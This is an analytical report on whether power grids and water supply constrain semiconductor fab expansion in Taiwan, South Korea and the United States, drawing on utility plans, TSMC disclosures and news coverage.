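A fab can lose wafers even when the country has plenty of spare generating capacity. If lightning strikes a transmission line, for example, the voltage falls across the surrounding network until switches cut off the damaged section, usually within a fraction of a second. A drop that only makes the lights flicker in a house may cause a fab's motors and control systems to shut down automatically to prevent damage.

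The effect of a power interruption on a wafer depends on which machine it is in. Etching machines use a plasma, a gas that an electric field keeps ionised, and the plasma goes out if its power supply fails. This leaves the film partly etched, to an unmeasured depth. Resuming the step could cut too deep, and there is often no way to put the film back. A wafer in a lithography machine is easier to save, because engineers can usually strip off the half-exposed resist and start again. If a vacuum pump stops, the change in pressure can stir up particles that settle on the wafer. If the exhaust scrubbers stop, safety systems cut off the gas to the machines those scrubbers serve, which interrupts those steps too.

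Wafers waiting between steps may also be damaged, since some freshly cleaned surfaces oxidise unless they enter the next machine within hours. Restarting takes far longer than the dip, because engineers have to restore the vacuum, temperature and clean air, and then check each machine with test wafers. Wafers spend months in production, so a fault near the end can waste most of the work and electricity put into them.

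Fabs use batteries and other uninterruptible power supplies to ride through short dips, and TSMC included this equipment in its energy-saving programme in 2025. It is relatively easy to protect control systems and the most sensitive machines this way, but hard to run a whole site from batteries for long, because a large fab can draw 100 MW or more. New power plants do little to prevent dips, which start with faults on lines and in substations, so fabs need a reliable local network as well as a healthy national reserve margin.

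### A boom year in which demand fell

Taiwan's electricity use fell by 0.3% in 2025 while its economy grew by 8.76%, but its chipmakers used more electricity. The Taipei Times (2025) reported in September that their consumption had reached a record, 9.53% higher than a year earlier. In December it was up 10.78%, while industrial consumption as a whole rose only 1.48%, according to 台灣綜合研究院's *2025年 12月份 EPI電力景氣指數* (2026), a monthly index from a Taiwanese research institute.

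TSMC alone used about 2.4 TWh more in Taiwan than in 2024. The national total still fell slightly, so all other users together must have used about 3 TWh less. Officials told Eco-Business that uncertainty over tariffs had reduced steel and petrochemical production, and that typhoons had kept the summer cooler than usual, which reduced air conditioning. In effect, the chipmakers used capacity that other users no longer needed. They can't count on that every year, because a hot summer or a recovery in steel would reverse some of the drop in demand.

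Still, it is evidence against a limit on total energy so far, and so is TSMC's construction. In July 2026 the ministry counted 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants that TSMC was running in Taiwan and another 13 under construction, in Hsinchu, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan, Kaohsiung and elsewhere. A company that expected to wait years for electricity would be unlikely to build on that scale.

The ministry expects electricity demand to grow faster as chipmakers and data-centre operators carry out expansion plans that they had delayed. Eco-Business does not report why they delayed them. Power could be the reason, but so could tariffs, customers' orders or late machines, so the delays alone do not show that power limited expansion.

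The price of electricity isn't holding TSMC back. Its 2025 energy-saving measures save 900 GWh a year and about NT$3.85 billion, or about NT$4.3 per kWh. At that price, the electricity it used in Taiwan cost about NT$110 billion, compared with net income of NT$1,718 billion. A 10% rise in tariffs would cost TSMC NT$11 billion, or about 0.6% of its net income. TrendForce reports that Fitch Ratings similarly expects most technology companies to absorb such an increase more easily than petrochemical and textile makers.

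Low tariffs can also leave Taipower, the utility, short of money to build the plants and lines that chipmakers need. The government froze the average price at NT$3.78 per kWh in March 2026, and Taipower had accumulated losses of NT$367 billion by the end of May. It has to borrow or ask the government for money to build. TSMC could afford to pay more for power, but that would help it only if the money got equipment built sooner.

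### Enough power in the wrong place

There is stronger evidence that delivering power to new factories could limit expansion. TrendForce estimates that chipmakers can finish a factory or an extension in two to three years, whereas a large power plant often takes more than ten, including the time to acquire land, pass an environmental review and deal with local opposition. Substations and transmission lines can face the same obstacles. Some companies move even faster by buying an existing factory and replacing its equipment. TrendForce warns that projects may face connection delays even when Taiwan as a whole has spare power, but it does not name a factory that has been delayed this way.

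Tseng, the Taipower chairman, has said that many companies now ask the utility about supply before taking any other step on an investment. This shows that power influences where they build, but not how many were refused or had to accept a later date. In October 2026 he called for the electricity industry to take part in technology companies' decisions as soon as possible, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taipower head wants power sector at the table in tech decisions* (2026). He would have less need to ask for this if Taipower had spare capacity wherever customers wanted it.

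Data centres face more explicit restrictions than chip factories. In August 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the grid was tight north of Hsinchu and that new large AI data centres there could face restrictions and would need assessments. He thought restrictions were less likely in central and southern Taiwan. None of the five places the ministry named for TSMC's new plants is north of Hsinchu, though the company also considers land, suppliers and staff when choosing sites.

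Data centres are a smaller load in total than chip factories. Operators have applied for about 1.15 GW by 2035, and the government has set aside another 2 to 3 GW in case demand is higher. Taipower expects the chip industry's peak demand to grow by 7.6 GW over much the same period. But a data centre concentrates its demand in a much smaller building and can be built in the middle of a city, where the network was not designed to carry such a load.

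The largest concentration of demand will come from fabs. The Southern Taiwan Science Park, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips, covers about 11 square kilometres, or 0.03% of the country. Tseng's slides put its load at around 4 GW by 2035, or 8% of national consumption. By November, Taipower was forecasting 4 GW in 2031, with a 9% share, according to *Taiwan's power density tops Japan, South Korea* (Liu, 2026). The two percentages are consistent, because a 4 GW peak at the chip industry's usual 85% average load comes to about 30 TWh a year, which is 9% of Taipower's implied total for 2031 and 8% of the total for 2035. Only the date seems to have changed, moving four years earlier.

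Four gigawatts on 11 square kilometres is about 360 watts per square metre of the park, including its roads and lawns. Solar panels produce around 200 watts per square metre in full sunshine and nothing at night, so covering the whole site with them would not meet the demand. Nearly all the power has to arrive through transmission lines, and those lines and their substations will determine how quickly the park can grow.

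Taipower would like electricity demand to move closer to supply, and has urged chipmakers to choose cities that accept power plants. Data centres can be built beside a power station and send their results over optical fibre, but fabs have fewer possible locations because they depend on nearby suppliers and engineers. Some of their work could still be moved. SemiVision Research gives the example of burn-in, a test that runs finished chips hot for long periods to find weak ones. It uses a lot of electricity and doesn't need to happen next to a fab.

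The government also wants large users to supply some of their own electricity. In July 2026 a legislative committee discussed a bill that would require them to install generators and storage. The initial proposal set the threshold at 5 MW of contracted capacity, and the ministry counted more than 700 companies at or above that level. The ministry suggested a transition of about five years and allowances for factories with little space.

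Saleem presents the bill as forcing TSMC to generate all its own power, which is very unlikely. Legislators had not yet decided what proportion a company would have to install, and TrendForce expects the equipment to reduce peak demand and provide backup rather than replace Taipower. Still, a company that has to build a gas plant for its fab will need land, permits and a fuel supply, which could cause new delays. Batteries that discharge in the evening would help when the grid is weakest.

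### Clean power

Taiwan falls furthest short of what chipmakers have asked for on clean electricity. TSMC has committed to using 60% renewable electricity by 2030 and 100% by 2040, partly because its customers have their own climate targets. In Taiwan, its renewable share was 11.4% in 2025, up from the 6.2% that Chao estimated for 2024.

TSMC has signed contracts for 7.3 GW of renewable capacity, which should eventually supply about 15.8 TWh a year. If it uses 40 TWh in Taiwan in 2030, getting 60% of that from renewables would take 24 TWh, so Chao expects it to fall short by about 8 TWh. The gap could be smaller because the 60% target applies to the whole company, and overseas sites that run entirely on renewable power can make up for some of the shortfall in Taiwan. It could also be larger, since Chao assumes that every contract delivers by 2030 and that all of the power goes to Taiwan,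 while TSMC has disclosed neither a schedule nor a regional split.

Other companies also want renewable electricity. Taiwan generated 38.5 TWh from all renewable sources in 2025. Taipower's slides put the chip industry's demand for renewable power at 48 TWh in 2030 and 88 TWh in 2035, assuming the industry aims to get 60% and then 80% of its electricity from renewables. All industry together would want 100 TWh in 2030 and 153 TWh in 2035.

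The government's targets would not cover this even if Taiwan met them. The government plans 31.2 GW of solar and 10.97 GW of offshore wind by 2030, rising to 35.02 and 18.41 GW by 2035. If solar panels average 14% of their maximum output over a year and offshore turbines 40%, which are reasonable values for Taiwan, this capacity would generate about 77 TWh in 2030 and 107 TWh in 2035. The chip industry's demand alone would equal more than 60% of the 2030 output and more than 80% of the 2035 output. Several offshore wind developers have also cancelled contracts or fallen behind schedule.

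More solar panels at fabs would be worthwhile, but they would supply little of the electricity the fabs use. TSMC had about 8.45 MW of panels at its Taiwanese sites in 2025, against an average demand of almost 3 GW. Chao compares the 8.45 MW unfavourably with the 14.6 MW above the car park at TSMC's Arizona fab.

Yu (2026) concludes in *Taiwan can power its AI chip boom* that Taiwan has enough electricity for the industry's expansion but not enough green energy. That seems right for the next few years, with the reservation about 2028 and 2029. A fab runs just as well on gas power, and the penalties for using it look bearable. TSMC estimates that even if Taiwan's carbon fee rises to NT$1,200–1,800 per tonne by 2030, the cost would equal about 1% of its revenue. The shortage of green energy would slow TSMC's expansion in Taiwan only if customers began to refuse chips made with fossil power,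 or if regulators made clean supply a condition for new fabs. Otherwise gas will make up most of the shortfall, and Taiwan's chipmakers will depend even more on fuel that arrives by sea.

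## Has a lack of power delayed chip factories outside Taiwan?

A lack of power has not clearly delayed chip factories outside Taiwan so far. Such a delay is most likely at Yongin in South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix plan to finish fabs before some of the long-distance power lines that should supply them are ready. But grid power reached the first site there in July 2026, while SK hynix was still building. In New York, Micron's first fab slipped by about two years, apparently because of labour and construction times. In Texas, SpaceX and Tesla intend to generate their own power.

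### Yongin's missing gigawatts

In Yongin, a city south of Seoul, SK hynix is developing four fabs in the "general industrial complex", which needs 6 GW, and Samsung plans six in the "national industrial complex", which needs 9 GW. According to Digital Today, the National Assembly Research Service estimates that the whole cluster will need 15 to 16 GW at full operation, about a quarter of demand in the Seoul metropolitan area. Local supply is about 1.9 GW. For comparison, Taipower expects the peak demand of Taiwan's entire chip industry to reach 14.6 GW in 2035.

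The estimate of 15 GW for Yongin looks high. If the fabs drew 85% of that on average, the same ratio as in Taiwan, they would use about 110 TWh a year. At TSMC's 2025 average of 1,920 kWh per wafer, that would be enough for 58 million wafers, nearly four times as many as TSMC shipped that year. The Korean fabs will be very large, and future memory wafers may take more electricity, but ten fabs are unlikely to make that many. Samsung and SK hynix have probably asked for a lot of spare capacity, which makes sense if they fear a queue for power. But even a third of the estimate would be 5 GW, which is more than Yongin has.

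The shortage is mainly one of transmission because South Korea generates much of its power on the coasts, while the fabs are inland. Nuclear and gas plants stand on the east coast, and the southwestern region of Honam has a lot of renewable power. KEPCO, the state-owned utility, plans to connect both regions to Yongin with 1,153 km of 345-kilovolt lines by 2036, at a cost of 37 trillion won, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea's $880 billion chip and AI plan faces big power and water challenges*. (Digital Today gives the cost as 37 billion won, which must be a slip.)

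KEPCO's record makes the 2036 date doubtful. One earlier transmission line, from Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong, took 22 years, including more than a decade to choose the route. The delays cost the utility 1.17 trillion won.

A direct-current line from the east coast has had similar trouble. It is meant to carry 8 GW towards the capital, running 280 km on 436 towers. Half of the power would pass through a converter station in Hanam, on the edge of Seoul. KEPCO began planning the station in 2016 and meant to finish it in 2019. Residents objected, and in 2024 the city refused to let KEPCO expand the existing substation there.

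In the autumn of 2026 the government tried to reach a settlement with residents, holding 17 meetings in three months, according to Herald Economy's *‘동해안-수도권 송전선로 관문’ 동서울변환소 증설, 주민투표 부결* (2026). The climate ministry and KEPCO offered to put the equipment indoors and bury all 35 km of the connecting lines. Residents rejected the deal in December, with 57.3% voting against. The ministry still intends to go ahead, under a law that removes the city's veto by making the minister's approval count as all the local permits. The station is already seven years late.

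### Gas plants and a cable under a road

In May 2025 KEPCO completed a grid plan that included a new substation and connections for more than 10 GW at Yongin. The plan also replaced two proposed 4 GW links from Honam to the capital, both due in 2036, with four 2 GW links due in 2031, 2036 and 2038. In January 2026 about 6 GW of the 15 GW needed at Yongin still had no final supply plan, about 3 GW at each of the two complexes, although Financial News' *Yongin Semiconductor Cluster Power Shortage Resolved* (2025) had described the shortage as over.

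Gas-fired plants are meant to supply the cluster until the long transmission lines are ready. Tom's Hardware describes plans for six such plants inside the cluster, starting at about 3 GW in total and growing towards 10 GW. The ruling party's carbon-neutrality committee has demanded that the government drop them, and both chipmakers have promised to use only renewable electricity by 2050. So far, only three 1 GW plants are firmly committed, for completion by 2032. They will replace old coal plants, so they will add little to the country's total generating capacity. Their advantage is their location next to the fabs, which is good evidence that Yongin is limited by power delivery and not by a national shortage of energy.

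For SK hynix's complex, by contrast, KEPCO had signed agreements in 2021 and 2024 to supply all 6 GW, but local opposition to pylons left KEPCO without a workable route for half of that power, according to *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료* (황, 2026).

The governor of Gyeonggi suggested putting the cable under a new road instead. The Asia Business Daily's *Solution Found for Power Supply to SK Hynix-Led Yongin Semiconductor General Industrial Complex* reports that he and KEPCO's president signed a memorandum on 22 January 2026. The cable will run 27 km beneath Provincial Road 318, between Yongin and Icheon. The province will secure the land and pave the road, and KEPCO will lay the cable. The province estimates that doing both jobs at once will cut five years from the roadworks and 30% from the cost.

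SK hynix's complex got its first grid power by another route in July 2026, when KEPCO completed a new substation at Anseong and began supplying the complex through a line from there to the Dongyongin substation. 황 describes the SK hynix fab as still under construction in October, so the electricity seems to have arrived before production needed it.

### Fabs brought forward, lines left behind?

On 29 June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung announced a plan to double South Korea's memory production capacity within five years. As part of it, SK hynix brought forward the completion of its fourth Yongin fab from 2045 to 2033, and Samsung brought forward its last fab there by seven years. Tom's Hardware wrote in July that companies had sped up their fab schedules while the power lines remained years behind.

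That was a fair description in July, but KEPCO has since moved some of the lines too. On 12 August it revised its 2024 agreement with SK hynix and signed a second one with Samsung. The Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029* attributes both changes to the earlier fab dates.

| | SK hynix's complex | Samsung's complex |
|---|---|---|
| Expected need | 6 GW | 9 GW |
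| Under agreement by October 2026 | 6 GW | 6 GW, with the last 3 GW planned for 2027 |
| First supply | July 2026 | 2029 |
| Next steps | Extra local lines in 2031, east-coast route in 2032 | Three gas plants by 2032, more capacity on existing lines by 2035 |
| Long-distance lines still to settle | None listed | Links to the east coast and central regions, no date |

Under current plans, the claim no longer holds for SK hynix, whose last power lines should be ready a year before its last fab. It is still largely true for Samsung. KEPCO plans to supply Samsung's six fabs in stages until 2041, and nobody has set the dates or details of the long power lines that the later fabs will need.

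The new dates are also only plans. 황 points out that a supply agreement doesn't guarantee supply, because completion depends on permits and the progress of the fabs. If the east-coast route to SK hynix depends on the Hanam converter station, which seems likely, the residents' vote has already put 2032 in doubt. KEPCO also says it will adjust its grid schedule to match the fabs. This is sensible, but it will make it harder to tell later whether a late power line delayed a fab or the fab's own delay let KEPCO finish the line later.

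Demand could also change the schedule. Soaring memory prices funded the accelerated schedule, and Bank of America expects no meaningful output from the new plan until 2033 at the earliest. If prices fall before then, Samsung and SK hynix may slow down, and the grid may catch up even if its construction doesn't speed up.

As in Taiwan, the chipmakers could afford to pay more for power, but the utility, KEPCO, is short of cash to build. *Why Kepco wants five years of chipmakers’ power bills upfront* (Jo, 2026) reports that KEPCO asked the two companies to pay five years of electricity bills in advance, which would have been 25 trillion won. KEPCO's executives told a parliamentary committee that they proposed this because KEPCO has to cut its bond borrowing from five times its permitted base to twice that base by the end of 2027, according to *한전 사장 "호남 반도체 클러스터 전력망 비용 20% 미만 부담"* (황, 2026).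 Samsung alone made an operating profit of 89.4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026.

### A second hub in the southwest

Lee's announcement also included four memory fabs in Honam, two for each company, at a cost of 800 trillion won ($518 billion). The government has chosen the site of Gwangju's military airport for them, but the airport has to move first. The fabs will need about 6.3 GW, or 1.6 GW each, close to the 1.5 GW per fab calculated from Yongin's figures.

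The government announced the Honam hub with little more than an outline of how to power it. 김 (2026), in *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?*, notes that the plan mentioned renewables, nuclear power and fast grid connections but gave no schedule for new power plants or transmission lines. Working out such details took about two years at Yongin, and the government wants to develop the whole Honam site in five years instead of the usual ten.

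Agreement on the first stage came faster this time. One of the August agreements will supply the Honam complex with about 3 GW from 2029, through a branch from an existing transmission line and a substation inside the complex. A second stage should raise the total to about 6 GW, and KEPCO aims to sign that agreement by the end of 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *호남 반도체 산단 6GW 전력공급 협약 연내 추진…용인 9GW는 내년*. The second stage will need another 345-kilovolt line and another substation. KEPCO will probably look first at land along main roads and rivers, to avoid the disputes that have slowed other lines. The first stage costs 1.4 trillion won. KEPCO expects to pay less than 20% of this, and Samsung and SK hynix will pay the rest unless the state contributes.

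Power was one argument for choosing the southwest, but probably not the main one. Kim (2026), in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, an Associated Press report, links the choice to the government's wish to spread investment beyond Seoul, and notes that the region has little industry and has long supported Lee's party. Officials did cite the region's renewable energy as an advantage for chipmakers under pressure to use clean power. Earlier in 2026, the ruling party's branch in North Jeolla, also in the southwest, set up a committee to bring Samsung's Yongin fabs there. Supporters of the move pointed to the overloaded power lines around the capital.

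The region has surplus power, but not enough for the hub. *Reliance on nuclear power clouds southwestern chip cluster plan* (Nam, 2026) gives the climate ministry's estimate of 3 to 5 GW of surplus generating capacity, which leaves the hub 1.3 to 3.3 GW short. A senior official dismissed concerns about supply in *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan* (The Korea Times, 2026). But by then the climate minister was arguing that renewables alone could not easily provide the steady supply that fabs need, and the government was considering four more reactors, two of them at Honam's Hanbit nuclear plant.

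A reactor usually takes about 15 years. The minister thinks seven years is possible with a suitable site, but even that is too slow for fabs that open in 2029. Hanbit's spent-fuel pools were also more than 85% full in March 2026 and should fill up by 2030.

The southwestern hub also competes with Yongin for electricity. KEPCO's grid plan has four links that would carry 8 GW from Honam to the capital region. If the new fabs use up Honam's surplus, those links will have much less to carry until someone builds more solar farms, wind farms or reactors. Moving fabs closer to the power supply eases the transmission problem, but the two hubs together would need about 21 GW, and South Korea could also run short of generation.

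Samsung seems to take the risk seriously. Its think tank is hiring energy specialists from among current and former government officials, according to *Samsung bolsters energy team as chip projects test power supply* (Wang, 2026).

### Micron in New York

Micron, an American memory maker, is building four fabs at Clay, near Syracuse. At full size they would use about 16 TWh a year, according to NY Rural Water, an average of 1.8 GW. All of TSMC's sites outside Taiwan together averaged about 0.3 GW in 2025. Each Micron fab would average less than 0.5 GW, under a third of what Yongin's planners allow per fab. Part of the difference is that Yongin's figure is a maximum and Micron's is an average, and Korean fabs may also be larger. Still, the difference is another sign that Yongin's figure includes a lot of headroom.

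Unlike Yongin, Micron's site already has a large substation nearby. The utility, National Grid, plans eight underground 345-kilovolt circuits, two for each fab, and the longest is only 2.07 miles. ENR's *New York Greenlights Power Link for Micron’s $100B Megafab* reports that state regulators approved the link on 16 October 2025. Local officials say the electrical system can handle the load, and the supply of power and water helped New York win the project.

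The fabs are late all the same, though none of the explanations below involves electricity. Micron originally planned to open the first in 2028, but its final environmental review moved this to the third quarter of 2030. The company cited the time it takes to build new fabs in the United States, and Construction Dive reports that a county official also blamed a shortage of labour. Micron's priorities may also have contributed, since it redirected about $1.2 billion of federal support from New York to a fab in Idaho, where it was speeding up construction.

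Permits also took time. The Commerce Department finished its environmental review only on 16 December 2025, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Micron poured the first concrete in July 2026, more than a quarter ahead of schedule, according to Obando's *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (2026). *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) still gives 2030 as the date for the first wafers.

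Power could matter more for the later fabs. National Grid is expanding its substation to serve the first two. *National Grid expands service for Micron site in Clay* (2026) puts the start of construction on the last two at 2028, whereas the environmental review had the third starting in 2035. If 2028 is right, National Grid will have to supply them several years earlier than it expected. In testimony to Congress, Bhatia (2025), a Micron executive, warned that electricity demand across the United States would grow faster than it had in decades.

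### Terafab, the factory that plans to skip the grid

SpaceX and Tesla are planning a chip factory called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, with help from Intel. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion. At a public meeting in August 2026, the SpaceX official in charge of energy said, "We're bringing our own power," according to TechSpot's *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants* (2026). SpaceX plans gas plants and large batteries. Facilities Dive describes the gas plant as "gigawatt-scale", but some of its output may go to the computing that SpaceX also plans on the site.

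SpaceX told the county that the factory's operations "are not expected to use electricity from the grid", which does not rule out a backup connection. The site already has some heavy infrastructure from a former coal plant. Even so, the plan suggests that SpaceX sees the wait for a large grid connection as a threat to its schedule. Such a connection can take several years, and SpaceX wants the first phase running before the end of 2027.

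Power also influenced SpaceX's choice of site, though the company gave more weight to tax. In documents accompanying the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), SpaceX says it compared sites in four states on taxes, workers, permitting speed and infrastructure, including power. It calls a tax reduction the deciding factor, but it was applying for that reduction at the time.

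A good reason to prefer gas to solar for fabs is that they run day and night, so solar alone would take far more panels and storage. Facilities Dive repeats a different argument, that solar panels need inverters, which distort the current. That isn't a good reason, because batteries need inverters too, and SpaceX plans to use a lot of batteries.

During a winter storm in February 2021, when Texas's grid was close to collapse, Austin's utility told Samsung to shut down its fab there, and full production took more than a month to return. A power plant isolated from the grid would protect Terafab from such an order. But the cold also cut the state's gas supply that week, so a factory that depends on gas would need stored fuel to get through a similar storm.

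If Terafab misses its 2027 target, power is unlikely to be the main cause. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, points out that the company has no production-ready process for making 2 nm chips, and a fab cannot start without one. SpaceX was in talks with TSMC about the project in October 2026, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. Construction of the second phase should run from 2029 to 2031, which leaves more time to arrange a grid connection if SpaceX wants one.

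### Four years for a fab, 22 for a line

Companies can build fabs much faster than utilities can build long transmission lines, although choosing and preparing a new site for a fab can also take years.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Micron's second New York fab, construction | 3 years (planned) |
| Micron's first New York fab, from groundwork to opening | about 4 years (planned) |
| SK hynix's cluster in Gyeonggi, including the site | 9 years |
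| Hanam converter station | 10 years since planning began, unfinished |
| Bukdangjin–Sintangjeong line | 22 years |

Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that Micron expects to finish the building for its first New York fab in 2028 and bring the fab into operation around 2030, so about half the time from foundations to operation is for installing machines and getting the process to work. A utility that starts work when the foundations are laid has about four years to deliver full power. That is long enough to run a few miles of cable from an existing substation, but not to build a line across hundreds of properties if the owners object.

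Physical work accounts for only a small part of the difference. KEPCO spent 22 years on the Bukdangjin line, over half of them on work other than construction, if that includes both choosing the route and settling disputes. In Miryang, in the southeast, residents fought a line from a nuclear plant for about a decade, and two of them died by suicide during the protests. The government now plans to bury cables under new roads and override local permits, which would address the cause of these delays more directly than bigger budgets would.

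A chipmaker can avoid most of the wait for power by choosing a site with a suitable grid, as Micron did, or by generating power on site, as SpaceX plans to. Samsung and SK hynix chose to stay near Seoul, where their engineers and suppliers are, and rely on KEPCO to bring power to them. Their early fabs can run on local lines and gas, so any delay caused by electricity would probably come in the 2030s, when the later fabs need long-distance transmission lines.

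## How much water do chip factories need, and is water a separate limit?

TSMC's fabs took 127 million cubic metres of tap water in 2025, or about 8,500 litres for each wafer the company shipped. In some places, fabs take a large share of the local supply, which a drought can threaten even when electricity is plentiful. Water is therefore a separate limit from power, but it is easier to remove, because desalinating enough seawater to replace all of TSMC's tap water would add only about 1.5% to its electricity use. The harder part is building the desalination plants and pipelines before the fabs need the water.

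### Making water pure enough to rinse a wafer

Fabs use ultrapure water mainly to rinse wafers after each chemical bath. The water has to be pure because anything dissolved in it could stay on the wafer as it dries. Polishing machines also use a lot of it, and some 193 nm lithography machines hold a thin film of it between the lens and the wafer. Fabs make ultrapure water by removing salts, silica, bacteria and organic matter from tap water. So few dissolved ions remain that its electrical conductivity is thousands of times lower than that of tap water.

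Purification takes many steps. Activated carbon removes chlorine and organic matter. Pumps force the water through membranes that hold back most of the salt, a process called reverse osmosis. Ultraviolet lamps break up the remaining organic molecules, resins remove the last ions, and fine filters catch particles. Urea, which reaches rivers from fertiliser and sewage, passes easily through the membranes, so it needs separate treatment. TSMC reports using over 20% less of several purification chemicals after it adjusted its system for reclaimed wastewater, which contained less organic carbon and salt than its tap water. The fab electricity figures in earlier sections include the power for on-site purification.

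Exhaust scrubbers and cooling towers, which remove a fab's heat by evaporating water, can use water that is much less pure. Much of this water has already rinsed wafers. TSMC sorts its used water and liquid waste into 39 streams, because water containing hydrofluoric acid needs different treatment from water containing copper.

### Withdrawal, consumption and recycling

Withdrawal is the water a fab takes from outside. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Recycling is reuse inside the fab, which reduces withdrawal.

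| TSMC's water in 2025 | Million cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Tap water, Taiwan | 108.9 |
| Tap water, other countries | 18.2 |
| Reclaimed wastewater from treatment plants | 22.7 |
| Wastewater discharged | 97.7 |
| Consumption (withdrawal minus discharge) | 52.1 |
| Water recycled inside the fabs | 318.9 |

The recycled volume is more than twice the withdrawal because the same water can be reused several times and is counted each time. TSMC has recycled between 85% and 90% of its process water every year since 2021, but still consumes about a third of the water it withdraws. The true share consumed is slightly higher because the fabs also collect some rain and condensation.

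TSMC used an average of 153.3 litres of tap water per mask layer on each wafer in 2025. At that rate, an advanced wafer with 80 layers would take about 12,300 litres. The processor in one H100, excluding its memory, accounts for about 470 litres of this at the yield Greenpeace assumed.

TSMC also reports that it is 21% "water positive", meaning that it returned or replaced 21% of the water it used. Adding its reclaimed water to 8 million cubic metres of groundwater recharge in Kumamoto, Japan, and dividing by its withdrawals gives the same percentage. The recharge helps the area around TSMC's Japanese fab but does not add water to Taiwan's reservoirs.

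### Water before wafers

TSMC used 153.3 litres of tap water per layer in 2025, 9% more than in 2010. Newly built fabs took about a fifth of its tap water that year, and TSMC calculates that without them it would have used 122.3 litres per layer, 13% less than in 2010. This figure is also about a fifth lower than 153.3 litres, so TSMC must have attributed very few layers to the new fabs.

A new fab uses water throughout the months of testing before it ships wafers. Engineers have to flush the pipes and machines and keep the ultrapure water moving, because bacteria grow in standing water. The cooling towers evaporate water whenever the building's chillers run. Test wafers go through the same rinses as wafers for customers.

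Older fabs also use a lot of water when they run well below capacity. In 2023, TSMC made about 25% fewer layers than in 2022, but its tap water use fell by only 3%. A water utility therefore has to plan for the number of fabs in its area as well as the number of wafers they make.

### One reservoir system at a time

TSMC used about 299,000 cubic metres of tap water a day in Taiwan in 2025. Its share of the regional supply differs greatly between science parks:

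| Science park | TSMC, m³ per day | Regional supply, m³ per day | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 98,000 | 660,000 | 14.8% |
| Tainan | 120,000 | 970,000 | 12.4% |
| Taichung | 62,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.9% |
| Kaohsiung | 19,000 | 1,680,000 | 1.1% |

These figures cover only TSMC, so the chip industry's share is higher, especially in Hsinchu, where many other chipmakers operate. Kaohsiung's share is low partly because TSMC's fabs there are new. From 2026, a reclaimed water plant should supply those fabs with 25,500 cubic metres a day, more than their daily tap water use in 2025.

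Water is harder to move between regions than electricity. Taiwan hopes to finish a pipeline network linking its regions within two to three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026). Until then, fabs in the north can make only limited use of water stored in the south.

### The drought of 2021

No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, and by the following spring some reservoirs were below 5% of capacity. Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought* calls the drought one of the worst in the island's history. It came during a global chip shortage, when fabs were running at nearly full capacity.

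The government asked different users for very different sacrifices:

| Users | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Rice farmers | No irrigation on more than 74,000 hectares |
| Homes and businesses in Taichung and Miaoli | No supply on two days a week from 6 April |
| Factories in four northern and central areas | Up to 11% less water |
| Two science parks in Taichung | 15% less water from 6 April |

The 11% figure comes from KrASIA's *Taiwan’s chip industry under threat as drought turns critical*, and the Taichung restrictions come from the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*. The Vibes' *Taiwan imposes water rationing as drought worsens* (2021) describes the Taichung parks as exempt from rationing, which probably means they were spared the two-day shutoffs but still had to use less water.

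Farmers lost the most. A rice crop needs about 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare, so irrigating 74,000 hectares would have taken roughly 740 million cubic metres, nearly ten times the tap water TSMC used in Taiwan that year. In Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Diverts Water From Farmers to Chip Makers Amid Historic Drought*, a water official defends the diversion by saying the farmers would have had poor harvests even with irrigation. The government compensated them, but a rice farmer near the Hsinchu park told The Japan Times (2021) that the government was using money "to seal farmers' mouths shut" and that he feared losing his customers for years.

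Chip output doesn't seem to have fallen. *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use* (Barrett, 2021) reports that TSMC brought in water by truck and said repeatedly between February and May that production was unaffected. TSMC had reasons to reassure its customers, but its annual shipments also rose, from 12.4 million wafers in 2020 to 14.2 million in 2021. An annual total could hide a small loss in the spring, though not a long shutdown.

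This was a fairly mild test for the fabs, because the government took water from farmers and households first. The government had also warned of a 17% cut in Hsinchu and Taichung from 1 June if no rain came, according to Verdict. Heavy rain then began to refill the reservoirs. Today TSMC keeps two days' supply in tanks at each fab and arranges trucks and other sources to cover up to 20% of its needs during restrictions, according to its *2025 Climate and Nature Report*. These measures would cover a 17% cut but not a 40% one. Supplying even 20% of TSMC's current water use in Hsinchu by truck would take nearly 1,000 loads of 20 cubic metres a day.

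A repeat would also be harder to manage, since TSMC's tap water use in Taiwan has grown by 43% since 2021. The company rates drought as its most significant physical climate risk but expects it to cost less than 1% of revenue. In June 2026 its head said that he worried about water shortages but that TSMC's greatest shortage was of talent (AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026)).

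### Pipelines for Yongin

Samsung and SK hynix's ten planned fabs at Yongin, South Korea, would need 1.5 million tonnes (1.5 million cubic metres) of water a day, according to *반도체는 전력만 있으면 끝?* (권, 2026). This is five times the tap water TSMC uses in Taiwan. The cluster's expected power demand is also about five times TSMC's, so the water forecast probably includes similar headroom.

A state project will supply 1.07 million tonnes of this a day from large dams and treated sewage. Its first stage is a 47 km pipeline from Paldang Dam that will carry 310,000 tonnes a day. Construction started on 18 September 2026, beginning with the sections whose designs and permits were ready (이, 2026, *용인 반도체 산단 '물길' 뚫는다…하루 107만톤 공급망 구축 본격화*). The government has moved the first delivery forward from January 2031 to May 2029. That leaves little room for delay, because Samsung now plans to open its first Yongin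 fab in 2029 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung targets 2029 Yongin fab opening as infrastructure timetable tightens*).

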